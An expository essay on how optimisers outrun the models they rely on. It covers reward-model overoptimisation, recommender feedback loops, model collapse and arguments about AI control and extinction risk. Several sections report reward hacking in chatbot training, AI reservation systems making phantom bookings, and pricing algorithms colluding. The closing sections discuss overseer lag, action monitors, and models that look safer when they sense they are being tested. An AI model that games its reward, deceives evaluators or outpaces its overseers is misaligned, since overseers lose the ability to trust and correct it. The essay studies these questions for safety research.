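Once g exceeds c, control makes the world harder to follow. Resistance may also take forms that the model can't represent, as when drivers who dislike their assigned routes start sharing tips through a channel the app has no access to. The essay argues that an AI could not rely on agreements with people because humanity is difficult to control and almost unable to commit itself collectively, but the same traits mean that controlling people would take a lot of resources.

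### What slowing down costs

A slower optimiser gives up some of the benefit of acting. Suppose each unit of action earns 2 and the lag costs its own square, so that with the numbers from the start of the section the benefit per step is

2u − ((0.01 + 0.2u)/0.1)²

The benefit is greatest at u = 0.2, where it is 0.15. At u = 0.1 it is 0.11. At u = 0.4 it is −0.01, the same as doing nothing, because the larger errors cancel all the gains from the extra action. Slowing down therefore doesn't reduce the overall benefit if the optimiser was acting too fast to begin with. If actions produced larger gains, or errors did less harm, the best pace would be higher.

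A fixed limit on the size of actions can also be dangerous when only a strong action would work. The controller of the unstable plant, which could add or subtract at most 1, lost control once the deviation passed 2. If a designer capped its actions at 0.2 to help the model keep up, it would lose control once the deviation passed 0.4.

Competition makes slowing harder, because one company's restraint can allow another to speed up. Suppose two companies act on the same market with models that update equally fast. Each earns 2 per unit of its own action, but both companies' actions move the market, so both suffer the same lag.

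| Choice | Action of A | Action of B | Lag | Benefit to A | Benefit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Both slow down | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Only A slows down | 0.0375 | 0.1625 | 0.5 | −0.175 | 0.075 |
| Neither slows down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, neither company can gain by changing its pace alone, yet both do worse than if neither had acted. If only A slows down, B's most profitable response is to make up all the movement that A gave up, so the lag stays at 0.5 and the whole loss falls on A. Combined benefit is highest in the row where both slow down, but each company could then raise its own benefit from 0.0125 to 0.075 by speeding up while the other kept to the slower pace.

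The result depends on B being free to respond. If a regulation or a shortage of equipment held B at 0.1, A's restraint would reduce the lag to about 0.38. Both companies would gain equally from the smaller lag, but only A would give up earnings, so A's benefit would fall from −0.05 to −0.07 while B's would rise from −0.05 to 0.06.

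## What has been measured in learning systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, worked examples and simulations of simple systems. Researchers have also studied the loop in language models trained on human preferences, in recommenders that influence their users, and in generative models trained on the output of earlier ones.

| System | Model | Optimiser | Update rate | Source of movement |
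|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on preferences | Reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response | Training algorithm that raises the chatbot's predicted reward | Zero until somebody retrains the reward model | The chatbot starts to write different responses |
| Recommender | Estimate of what each user will click | Program that picks the items | Depends on how often the platform retrains | Users' tastes change, and so does the mix of users |
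| Generative model trained on model output | The generative model itself | Training algorithm that fits it to the latest data | Depends on the share of new real data | Earlier models' output enters the training data |

Poor results in these systems can come from lag or from approximation error. Refitting the model on the same amount of current data would remove the lag, but removing the approximation error would require a larger or better-designed model. If the model is accurate but the system still does harm, the objective is wrong.

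### Optimising against a fixed reward model

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's responses score higher. People's preferences stay the same, but training moves the chatbot towards responses unlike those people compared, and the reward model may misjudge these. In reward hacking, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model, on data that the decisions have shifted.

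Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each small model and recorded the gold score. They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and original responses. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

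R = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, it followed

R = d(α − βd)

Both curves rise and then fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10, drops to 2.0 at d = 20 and reaches zero at d = 28. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

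The gold model defines the objective in this experiment, so the objective can't be wrong. Larger reward models had a lower β, which points to approximation error. More data also helped, and models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The experiment can't isolate lag, because no reward model was refreshed. With human labellers, the objective could be wrong as well. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that won people's approval by only appearing to grasp a ball.

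### How much refreshing helps

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of refreshing the reward model. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example with d = 20, the score is 2.0 with one round, 6.2 with two, 8.6 with three and 10.3 with four, so each extra round helps less. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances are additive. It must fail when rounds become very short.

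Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested refreshing the reward model over four rounds. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons of the latest language model's responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

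In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences however Wolf and colleagues combined the data, as long as they restarted the language model from its original version each time. It stayed positive even when they trained the reward model only on the newest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so the improvement is good evidence that lag caused part of the original failure.

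Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. This method had four times as much data by the last round, so at least part of its extra gain came from having more data. Larger reward models also did better, as expected if approximation error contributes.

The improvements levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. This resembles the shrinking gains that Gao and colleagues predicted, but it doesn't test their formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest language model, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Updating a model therefore doesn't necessarily undo what the optimiser did while the model was wrong.

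They also point out that the usual proof that retraining reaches a performatively stable model doesn't apply, because reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the responses.

### What a single batch of comparisons can support

An owner who can't refresh the reward model could collect more comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much this can help. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If a policy learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the original is at most K, it can raise the average reward by at most

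σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If p = 1, the largest possible gain is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. The amount of data also limits how far the policy is worth moving. In this example, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 7 does not raise the bound with 600 comparisons. With 300,000, the limit is about 13.

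They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score closely followed √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

The proof assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without information about their rewards. Refreshing breaks this assumption, because earlier training has already made responses with high predicted rewards more common. The limit therefore doesn't apply directly to refreshed data, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive data collection to future work.

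### Correcting the reward during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and story writing. With a fixed reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

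The Dynalize method keeps the reward model but corrects its scores. Every five steps, a separate language model examines 32 recent responses and can propose a penalty for a habit that seems to raise the reward model's scores. Another language model then checks every new response for the penalised habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. The method drops a penalty once the habit disappears from the sampled responses.

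| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, fixed reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, fixed reward model | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and produced the main counselling scores. This overlap could have favoured Dynalize, but a different judge, Kimi-K3, also scored it clearly higher, 4.06 to 3.54 after 200 steps.

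Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model once, adding about 15,000 pairs. Each pair compared a good response that had none of the listed habits with a response that had at least one. Training against the new reward model again raised the benchmark score and then lowered it, and most of the habits that appeared were new. The retraining had corrected specific mistakes in the reward model, but further optimisation exploited others.

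This looks more like the queue example than the lorry example, because the chatbot moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. None of these experiments estimated the feedback strength k, so they don't show how often a reward model has to change to keep up. Some of Dynalize's advantage comes from its extra language models, which bring in information that the reward model lacks, rather than from speed.

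In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems and updated its reward model at every step. Each update used a correct answer from the language model and a version that another model had altered to make it wrong. A program checked both against a reference answer to confirm that the first was correct and the second was wrong. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for a language model with about a billion parameters.

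| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated every step | 42.7 |
| Answer-checking program alone | 42.2 |

Frequent updating prevented the collapse, but the answer-checking program alone did almost as well. In counselling, no program can check whether a reply is right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and that human preference data remains necessary. It also warns that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

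Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict these failures. Baldo and colleagues' original and retrained reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6% on their test set, and both failed under optimisation. Hong and colleagues' reward model started at 89.4% accuracy and stayed near 89.7% while they updated it, but the same starting model led to collapse when they kept it fixed. A fixed test set measures accuracy on old responses, so developers also need to test the reward model on the chatbot's current responses.

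### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can appear to change people's tastes when it has only changed what they see. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the football videos and 30% of the cooking videos it shows her. If it shows 50 of each, she clicks on 15 of each. If it then shows 90 football videos and 10 cooking videos, she clicks on 27 and 3. Football's share of her clicks has risen from 50% to 90%, but her tastes haven't changed.

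A researcher could test whether her taste has changed by showing her the original mix again and checking whether she still clicks on both kinds equally often. Comparing her with similar users who saw the original mix throughout would separate the recommender's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

The mix of users can change too. Suppose a recommender predicts the clicks of 500 users with 90% accuracy and those of another 500 with 70%, for an average of 80%. If half the less predictable users leave, the average rises to 83%, even though the recommender is no more accurate for either group.

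*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies incentives for an algorithm to change the data it receives through its own predictions or behaviour. One of its examples is a content recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by predicting its users better, as intended, or by changing who uses it. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. For example, a program that learns only from the next click gains nothing by changing its users, but it may start changing them if developers reward it for clicks over several months.

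*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change people's preferences. The method uses users' behaviour to learn how their preferences develop. It then compares the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. In simulations, penalising recommenders for moving preferences away from these two reference points kept preferences significantly closer to them. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the simulator's true values.

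A simulator's designers know its users' preferences exactly, but no such record exists for real people. The method also relies on an assumption about how users choose among the items they see. If that assumption is wrong, the method could misclassify a change in exposure as a change in taste. The results therefore support the penalty as a method, but they don't measure how much any real platform changes its users.

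The systems in these examples have the wrong objective. A recommender that retrained every hour could follow its users' changing tastes almost perfectly and still be causing the change, just as the app kept track of the highway while its lorries wore it down.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

When developers train a generative model on text or images generated by an earlier one, the new model inherits the old one's errors and adds its own. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Whether it happens depends on what developers do with the original data.

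Suppose a program estimates an average from a batch of real examples, with a typical squared error of v. It then generates a batch of the same size around its estimate, and the next program learns from that. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new random error, and the squared error after n rounds is nv. If developers instead keep all the batches, the one from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its random error moves the estimate by only 1/i as much. The squared error is then

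v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This never exceeds 1.65v. In a third scheme, each dataset is purely synthetic but grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic datasets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

These are squared errors in units of v. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) gives the same three patterns for linear regression, where the error grows linearly, grows logarithmically or stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by proving that the error in linear regression diverges with probability one if developers replace the data, and that the expected error stays within a fixed limit over all rounds if they keep it.

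A bounded error can still be a problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that in a linear model, even a small share of low-quality synthetic data eventually stops extra data from helping. Suppose 1% of the examples come from a model whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. They shift the estimate by 0.01 standard deviations, which adds a squared error of 0.0001 however large the dataset is. With 10,000 examples, the squared error from random sampling is also about 0.0001, so more data helps little. *Strong Model Collapse* uses "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling, whereas *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it to mean that the error grows without limit.

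*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, claims a much faster decline when synthetic data replace real data. It gives a lower limit on the expected total variation distance between the model and the real distribution, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

1 − exp(−T²D/(128πn))

Here T is the number of rounds, D is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. The formula's growth with T² seems too fast for ordinary refitting. Suppose D is 1 and a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to a million samples drawn from the previous curve. After 40,000 rounds, the squared error in the mean is typically only about 4% of the variance. The first and last curves would still largely overlap, but the formula gives a distance of at least 0.98. Growth with T² would make more sense if the errors in every round were in the same direction.

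The thesis also argues that even 1% real data changes the picture, and the simple example agrees. Suppose each new dataset replaces the old one but contains a share r of fresh real examples. Each round then removes a fraction r of the existing error, so r acts as the update rate η. The squared error settles at

v/(r(2 − r))

This is about 50v when r is 1%, 5.3v when it is 10% and 1.3v when it is 50%. Without real data, the update rate towards the truth is zero, so nothing corrects the accumulated errors. This is an extreme form of lag, even though the program fits its latest dataset as well as it can. Neither a larger model nor a different objective would supply the missing information.

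These calculations assume the real world stays the same. If the true average moves by 0.1 per round, a model with 1% fresh data eventually lags by 10, and one with 10% lags by 1. Keeping all the old data also causes lag, because a model trained equally on every batch would be about 5 behind after 100 rounds, even if all the batches were real.

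## The alignment arguments that rest on this question

Two arguments about advanced AI start from the claim that an optimiser can't track all the changes it causes. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, concludes that an AI that no longer needed people would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for them. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that an AI built to treat the world as fixed is unlikely to cooperate. The claim can also seem reassuring, because a dangerous AI that lost track of the world might fail, so its implications depend on whose model falls behind.

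### Whose model falls behind

Suppose a council lets the navigation app choose routes for lorries at night. The app has to minimise travel time while sending no more than 100 lorries down any one street.

If the app's travel times go out of date, it picks slow routes. It fails at its own task, and the drivers soon notice.

The council's picture of the app can go out of date even when the app is working perfectly. Suppose the council audits the app every January, and in February an update starts sending lorries past a hospital. The council doesn't find out for eleven months. Giving the app better traffic data wouldn't help, because its travel times are already accurate and it already obeys the rule.

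The rule can also go out of date, even if the app and the council have all the facts. Residents accepted 100 lorries a night when the council wrote the rule. If they now want no more than 40, the rule is wrong by 60. A fixed rule has an update rate of zero, so if residents' wishes keep moving away from it, the error has no limit.

The gap can also shrink without anyone revising the rule. Suppose residents get used to the noise, and each year the number of lorries they will accept moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 100. After ten years the gap has fallen from 60 to about 21. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift": an AI's actions change the values by which people later judge it. The tracking error falls, as it did for the lender whose high interest rates made borrowers default, but the residents may not be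 better off.

One alternative to a fixed list of values is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. If people repeat the process from time to time, the specification can be updated. Großmann considers this approach more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

A specification that judges actions by their consequences also depends on an accurate model of the world. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding mechanism. The company's intentions and the AI's behaviour haven't changed, but the same help may now be dangerous.

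### Ellen's argument

*The Control Problem* sets out an argument that Ellen learned from a mentor, Forrest Landry. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as self-sufficient learning machinery that would learn across many domains and maintain and replace its own parts without people. A fully automated economy would qualify, but current AI systems don't because they depend on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations.

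Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* sets a minimal standard of safety. Conditions around the planet must stay within the range that people need to survive, in theory forever and in practice for more than a thousand years.

The argument has five steps:

1. To control its effects, an AI needs a feedback loop. It has to detect effects, model its environment, simulate what will happen, compare the results with its reference values and make corrections.
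2. Every part of this loop misses something. Sensors pick up only some effects, models leave out variables, small errors grow in chaotic systems, and corrections arrive late.
3. The AI's parts wear out, so it has to make new ones, and its hardware and code keep changing. Parts whose side effects happen to help them last or spread become more common.
4. The AI's feedback loop can't catch all of these side effects.
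5. Machines and people need different conditions, so the environment gradually moves towards what machines need and out of the range in which people can live.

As an example of the different needs, Ellen points out that making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C and computers run best when very cold, whereas people need roughly room temperature.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence. It requires no plan, unlike instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that AIs with many different goals would all plan to acquire things like computing power. Suppose a cooling system happens to dry the air around a factory, and the drier air protects nearby machines from rust. More of those machines survive, and if they help build more cooling systems, the air gets drier still, even though no program had dry air as a goal.

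The essay concludes that nobody can guarantee that the risk of human extinction from such an AI stays below any reasonable limit. It also makes the stronger claim that extinction becomes ever closer to certain over time. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt from a longer post by Ellen, gives Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, infers that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

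In the queue example, the error grew without limit once the feedback strength k exceeded the update rate η. The stronger conclusion is, in effect, that the error must eventually grow in the same way for some condition that people need to survive.

### From incomplete modelling to failed control

An AI that is only a small part of the world can't model all of its effects on the world. Ellen adds that the gaps compound across the stages of the feedback loop. If each of the five stages handles 90% of effects, and the gaps are independent, the whole loop handles only 59%.

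That percentage doesn't show whether control fails. A thermostat has no model of the air currents in a room, yet it can keep the room at 20 °C by measuring the temperature and turning on the heat when it drops, whether the cause is an open window or a cold night. A regulator needs information only about the variables that matter to its objective, and under the data-rate theorem, only about those whose errors grow.

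Ellen accepts that control is never complete and asks whether more control is possible than is necessary. But *The Control Problem* doesn't measure either amount, and it omits the formal reasoning for brevity. It calls the example of temperature and pressure misleading, because machines would also need countless other conditions that the AI's feedback loop couldn't cover.

The safety standard, however, concerns what people need. Suppose people need 200 conditions to stay within certain limits. A regulator could measure those 200 and correct any that moved too far, without tracing every effect of every machine. It would have to know which conditions to measure, notice changes in time and have strong enough means to correct them. These requirements are demanding. For example, a pollutant that causes illness only after 20 years could pass every check until it was too late to prevent the harm.

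The regulator would also have to last as long as the machines. Its parts wear out too, and Ellen argues that any system of checks that slows the machines' reproduction will itself be selected out. Whether this happens depends on the rates. Suppose a harmful variant of a component spreads 5% faster per step than the standard version. If inspectors remove 10% of the variants at each step, the variant's numbers relative to the standard version are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, so it dies out even though the inspectors miss most copies. If they remove only 4%, the factor is 1.008, and the variant's relative numbers double about every 87 steps.

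Ellen also points out that error correction favours whatever it can't detect. In the same example, if one harmful variant in a thousand can evade inspection and inspectors eliminate all the others, then after about 142 steps the evaders will be as common as all the harmful variants were at the start. Measuring the air, water and food that people need could reveal the evaders by their effects, but only after they had done some damage.

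### Objections to Ellen's argument

Some critics object that failure isn't logically necessary, because some controllers in some worlds would manage their side effects, even though others wouldn't. The component inspectors who remove 10% of variants are a simple case of success.

Ellen replies that the real world is different because control works through a limited set of sensors and actuators, while selection can work through any physical effect. Ellen adds that as the machinery grows, it controls a smaller share of its own effects. But Ellen is again counting effects without showing that any of the uncontrolled ones both grow and threaten people.

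Other critics suggest that a well-designed AI could, before acting on the world, solve the problem by building a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted. A critic quoted in *The convergent dynamic we missed* proposes a large population of copies that keep checking each other's software and switch off any copy that has changed. Three independent checks that each miss one corruption in a thousand would together miss one in a billion. The critic adds that engineering already works much faster than selection.

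Ellen answers that this kind of error correction suits simple faults such as a flipped bit, where the right value is clear. It is much harder to define an error in a neural network's output or in the way several automated factories affect one another. This reply is strong for machinery that learns, because comparing copies shows whether the software has changed, but a learning system has to change. The checkers therefore need a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and using three checkers instead of one doesn't help if they all share the same mistaken standard.

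Ellen argues that design is less comprehensive than selection. Engineers developed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself.

The critic also lists ways an aligned AI could avoid the outcome the argument predicts. It could rebuild itself from biological materials, keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, or recognise the danger and shut itself down. If any one of these works, the stronger conclusion is false.

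Ellen replies that a biological system would no longer be AGI as defined, and that relying on the AI to stay aligned assumes what is in dispute. The reply about biology narrows the claim without showing that a biological system would be dangerous. The reply about alignment is fair if the critic is guaranteeing that the AI would stay aligned, but to refute a claim of impossibility, the critic only needs to show that it could. Ellen also says that the argument is about what AGI would become if it continued to exist, so it doesn't cover an AI that shut itself down early.

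The weaker conclusion is better supported. Nobody in these exchanges shows how to guarantee that self-sufficient machinery would stay safe for a thousand years, and Ellen argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build it. The lack of a guarantee may be a good reason not to build it, but it doesn't prove that safety is impossible.

### How optimisation can undermine itself

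Trivedi and colleagues make a related argument about AI systems that people still maintain. They describe a scenario set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Although each system has done exactly what its objective required, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, prices surge for places that don't exist, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

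Their other main example is radiology. Junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while senior ones lose skills they no longer practise. The radiologists catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the AI then learns from their confirmations.

The paper calls AI "solipsistic" if it is built on three assumptions: that the environment doesn't depend on the AI's policy, that the data will look the same after deployment as in training, and that other agents are only things to predict. In the extreme case, a superintelligence built this way could foresee everything except how the world would respond to its own deployment. The paper defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can do better by changing alone.

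The appendix compares two measures of a policy's performance. J<sub>train</sub> is the expected reward if everyone else behaves as in the historical data, and J<sub>deploy</sub> is the expected reward once they have adapted. A policy is self-undermining if the change that raises J<sub>train</sub> fastest lowers J<sub>deploy</sub>.

A simplified version of the restaurant example shows how this works. Suppose x phantom bookings would secure x extra tables if the restaurants didn't react. In fact, restaurants overbook r tables for every phantom booking, and each overbooked table costs the AI's users b tables. Then

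J<sub>train</sub> = x

J<sub>deploy</sub> = x − brx = (1 − br)x

With b = 0.5 and r = 1, each phantom booking still gains half a table. With r = 3, it loses half a table, although it looks as good as ever in the historical data.

The paper's proof makes the same argument for any smooth policy. It splits the change in J<sub>deploy</sub> into a direct effect, which is positive, and an indirect effect through other people's responses, which it assumes is harmful. If the responses are strong enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one. The proof doesn't show when exploitation will provoke such a strong response, so in the restaurant example somebody would have to measure r.

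### Does harder exploitation bring faster adaptation?

Trivedi and colleagues also claim that the more aggressively an optimiser exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and destroy it. They reason that larger losses give people a stronger incentive to respond. Their formal definition can't support this claim, because it compares performance before and after adaptation and doesn't measure how quickly people adapt.

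This is often true, but the incentive also depends on how the losses are spread. A program that takes £1,000 from each of ten people will soon face complaints. One that takes a penny from each of a million people takes the same £10,000, and most of its victims will never notice. Even people who notice a loss may have nowhere else to go. The paper itself warns that network effects and habits can lock a society into a bad equilibrium.

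Sometimes an optimiser benefits when others adapt to it. The paper cites evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to charge above competitive prices without explicitly communicating. As the algorithms adapt to each other, profits rise and customers pay more, so the optimisation harms society without undermining itself.

The radiology example may work in the same way. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 tumours and skilled radiologists catch 6 of those 10, so 4 go unnoticed. If the radiologists lose practice and catch only 2, then 8 go unnoticed. Unnoticed tumours have doubled, but the AI's recorded mistakes have fallen from 6 to 2, so it appears to its developers to have improved.

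Adaptation may also work but be too slow to protect people, because institutions adjust much more slowly than developers can update an AI. Suppose an optimiser finds a new loophole every 10 days and regulators take 200 days to close each one. Every loophole eventually closes, but about 20 are open at any time. Halving the regulators' response time would reduce this to about 10.

The resulting equilibrium can be worse than the old one even if everyone can predict it. The paper defines equilibrium selection risk as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. If phantom bookings move a city from an arrangement that gives its residents a welfare of 10 to one that gives them 6, the risk is 4, no matter how accurately the AIs then forecast the demand for tables.

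### The alternative views

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how everyone would respond. They answer that a new AI creates situations with no precedent, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. An AI that models people who are modelling it also has to stop at some level, where it again treats them as fixed.

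The point about reactions is too strong as a general rule, because whether people's reactions defeat a prediction depends on how they react. In the two-road town, a forecast could allow for the drivers' response and be exactly right. No forecast could be right about the concert traffic, because drivers always did the opposite of what it implied. The paper also argues that even an AI that could foresee every response would lack the legitimacy to settle disagreements about values on people's behalf, since open societies expect those affected to be able to contest important decisions.

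Another objection is that existing laws and institutions are enough. The paper's reply is that an AI can search the rules for gaps faster than regulators can close them, and that external constraints weren't enough for earlier technologies either. Cars needed seatbelts and crumple zones, and drugs needed clinical trials before they went on sale.

The paper accepts the argument that competition can favour cooperative AI when the same identifiable parties deal with each other repeatedly and can punish bad behaviour, but argues that AI systems are often anonymous and that much of the harm falls on outsiders. It responds to proposals to train AI to be cooperative by arguing that such training rewards good behaviour on a fixed set of examples, whereas people adapt to the trained system.

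Others worry that many interacting AIs would be harder to oversee than a single well-aligned one. Trivedi and colleagues respond that a single AI would still have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it, and that if it were slightly misaligned, nothing else would compensate.

The last objection is that AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. The paper points to algorithmic price-fixing, political polarisation and the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices as smaller failures. It warns that the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the evidence is undeniable. These cases show that interacting algorithms can do harm, but they don't show how much worse the harm would get with more capable algorithms.

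### Whether lag would stop a dangerous AI

If an AI changes the world faster than it can revise its model, its plans should start to fail. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds only 12% of the time. But these failures protect people only from harms that require the whole plan to succeed, because if a plan fails at step 15, the first 14 steps have still had their effects.

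A model's errors also cause harm of their own. Suppose a program controls a dam and is set to keep the river at 3 metres in a town that floods at 5. The river is at 4.5 metres, but the program's estimate is still 2, so it releases enough water to raise the river by a metre. The river reaches 5.5 metres and floods the town, missing the target in a way that a more accurate model would have prevented.

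A system with bad information can also do damage for years. Großmann describes research by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on software that decides where to send police. Officers record more crime wherever they patrol, and the software then sends more officers there. In a simple version of this loop, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records start with 6 incidents in one and 4 in the other. Each day the software sends a patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one more incident there. After 100 days the records show 106 incidents in the first district and 4 in the second. Each entry is correct, but the software's estimate of where crime happens is badly wrong, and nothing in the loop corrects it.

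Lag also takes time to build up. In the queue example, the error was still small after 20 steps, even in cases where it later grew without limit. An AI that could do irreversible damage that early would do it with a fairly accurate model. An AI could also slow down until its model caught up, or hold parts of the world still so that it had less to predict. Holding them still might itself harm the people living there.

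Fast change may handicap the overseers even more than the AI. Suppose the world moves by one unit a day. If the AI corrects half its error each day, it settles two units behind. If its overseers correct 2% of theirs, they settle 50 units behind. Slowing the AI's learning would make its mistakes larger without helping the overseers see them.

Lag would be most useful as a safeguard if it caused an AI's early attempts at harm to fail in small, visible ways. People could then intervene before the AI tried anything bigger. But this works only if they notice the failures and understand them in time.

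### Keeping AI development within reach of oversight

Suppose an AI's behaviour changes by one unit a month as its developers update it, and its overseers correct a tenth of the error in their picture of it each month. Their picture will settle at 10 units behind the AI's actual behaviour. Either halving the pace of development or doubling the overseers' correction rate would reduce this lag to 5 units.

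A 12-month pause in changes to the AI would reduce the overseers' lag from 10 to 2.8. If development then resumed at the old pace, the lag would climb back to about 8 within a year. A pause therefore has a lasting benefit only if people use it to improve oversight, or if development is slower afterwards.

Großmann raises a similar objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann argues that the institute's position treats alignment as something researchers can solve once, even though AI systems and the societies around them keep changing. If Großmann is right, developers would need continuing oversight even after a successful pause.

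More frequent checks don't help if the AI behaves differently during them. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. If the AI seems three units safer than it is, the overseers' error settles at 13 instead of 10. Halving the pace of development would reduce the error only to 8, because the three units of bias would remain.

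Some monitors check each action before the AI carries it out, which can prevent harm but slows the AI down. Others review actions afterwards, which avoids the delay, but the overseers may learn of a harmful action too late to undo it.

Checks on individual actions can still miss how people respond to a system over time. Trivedi and colleagues therefore call for dynamic evaluation, in which the people or programs used in a test adapt to the AI being tested. They report that most current tests are fixed, and that when a test does include other participants, they usually follow a script. One of their options is to bring real people back for several sessions, with time in between for their habits to change. If such a test took six months and the developer released a new version every month, the results would describe an AI six versions out of date.
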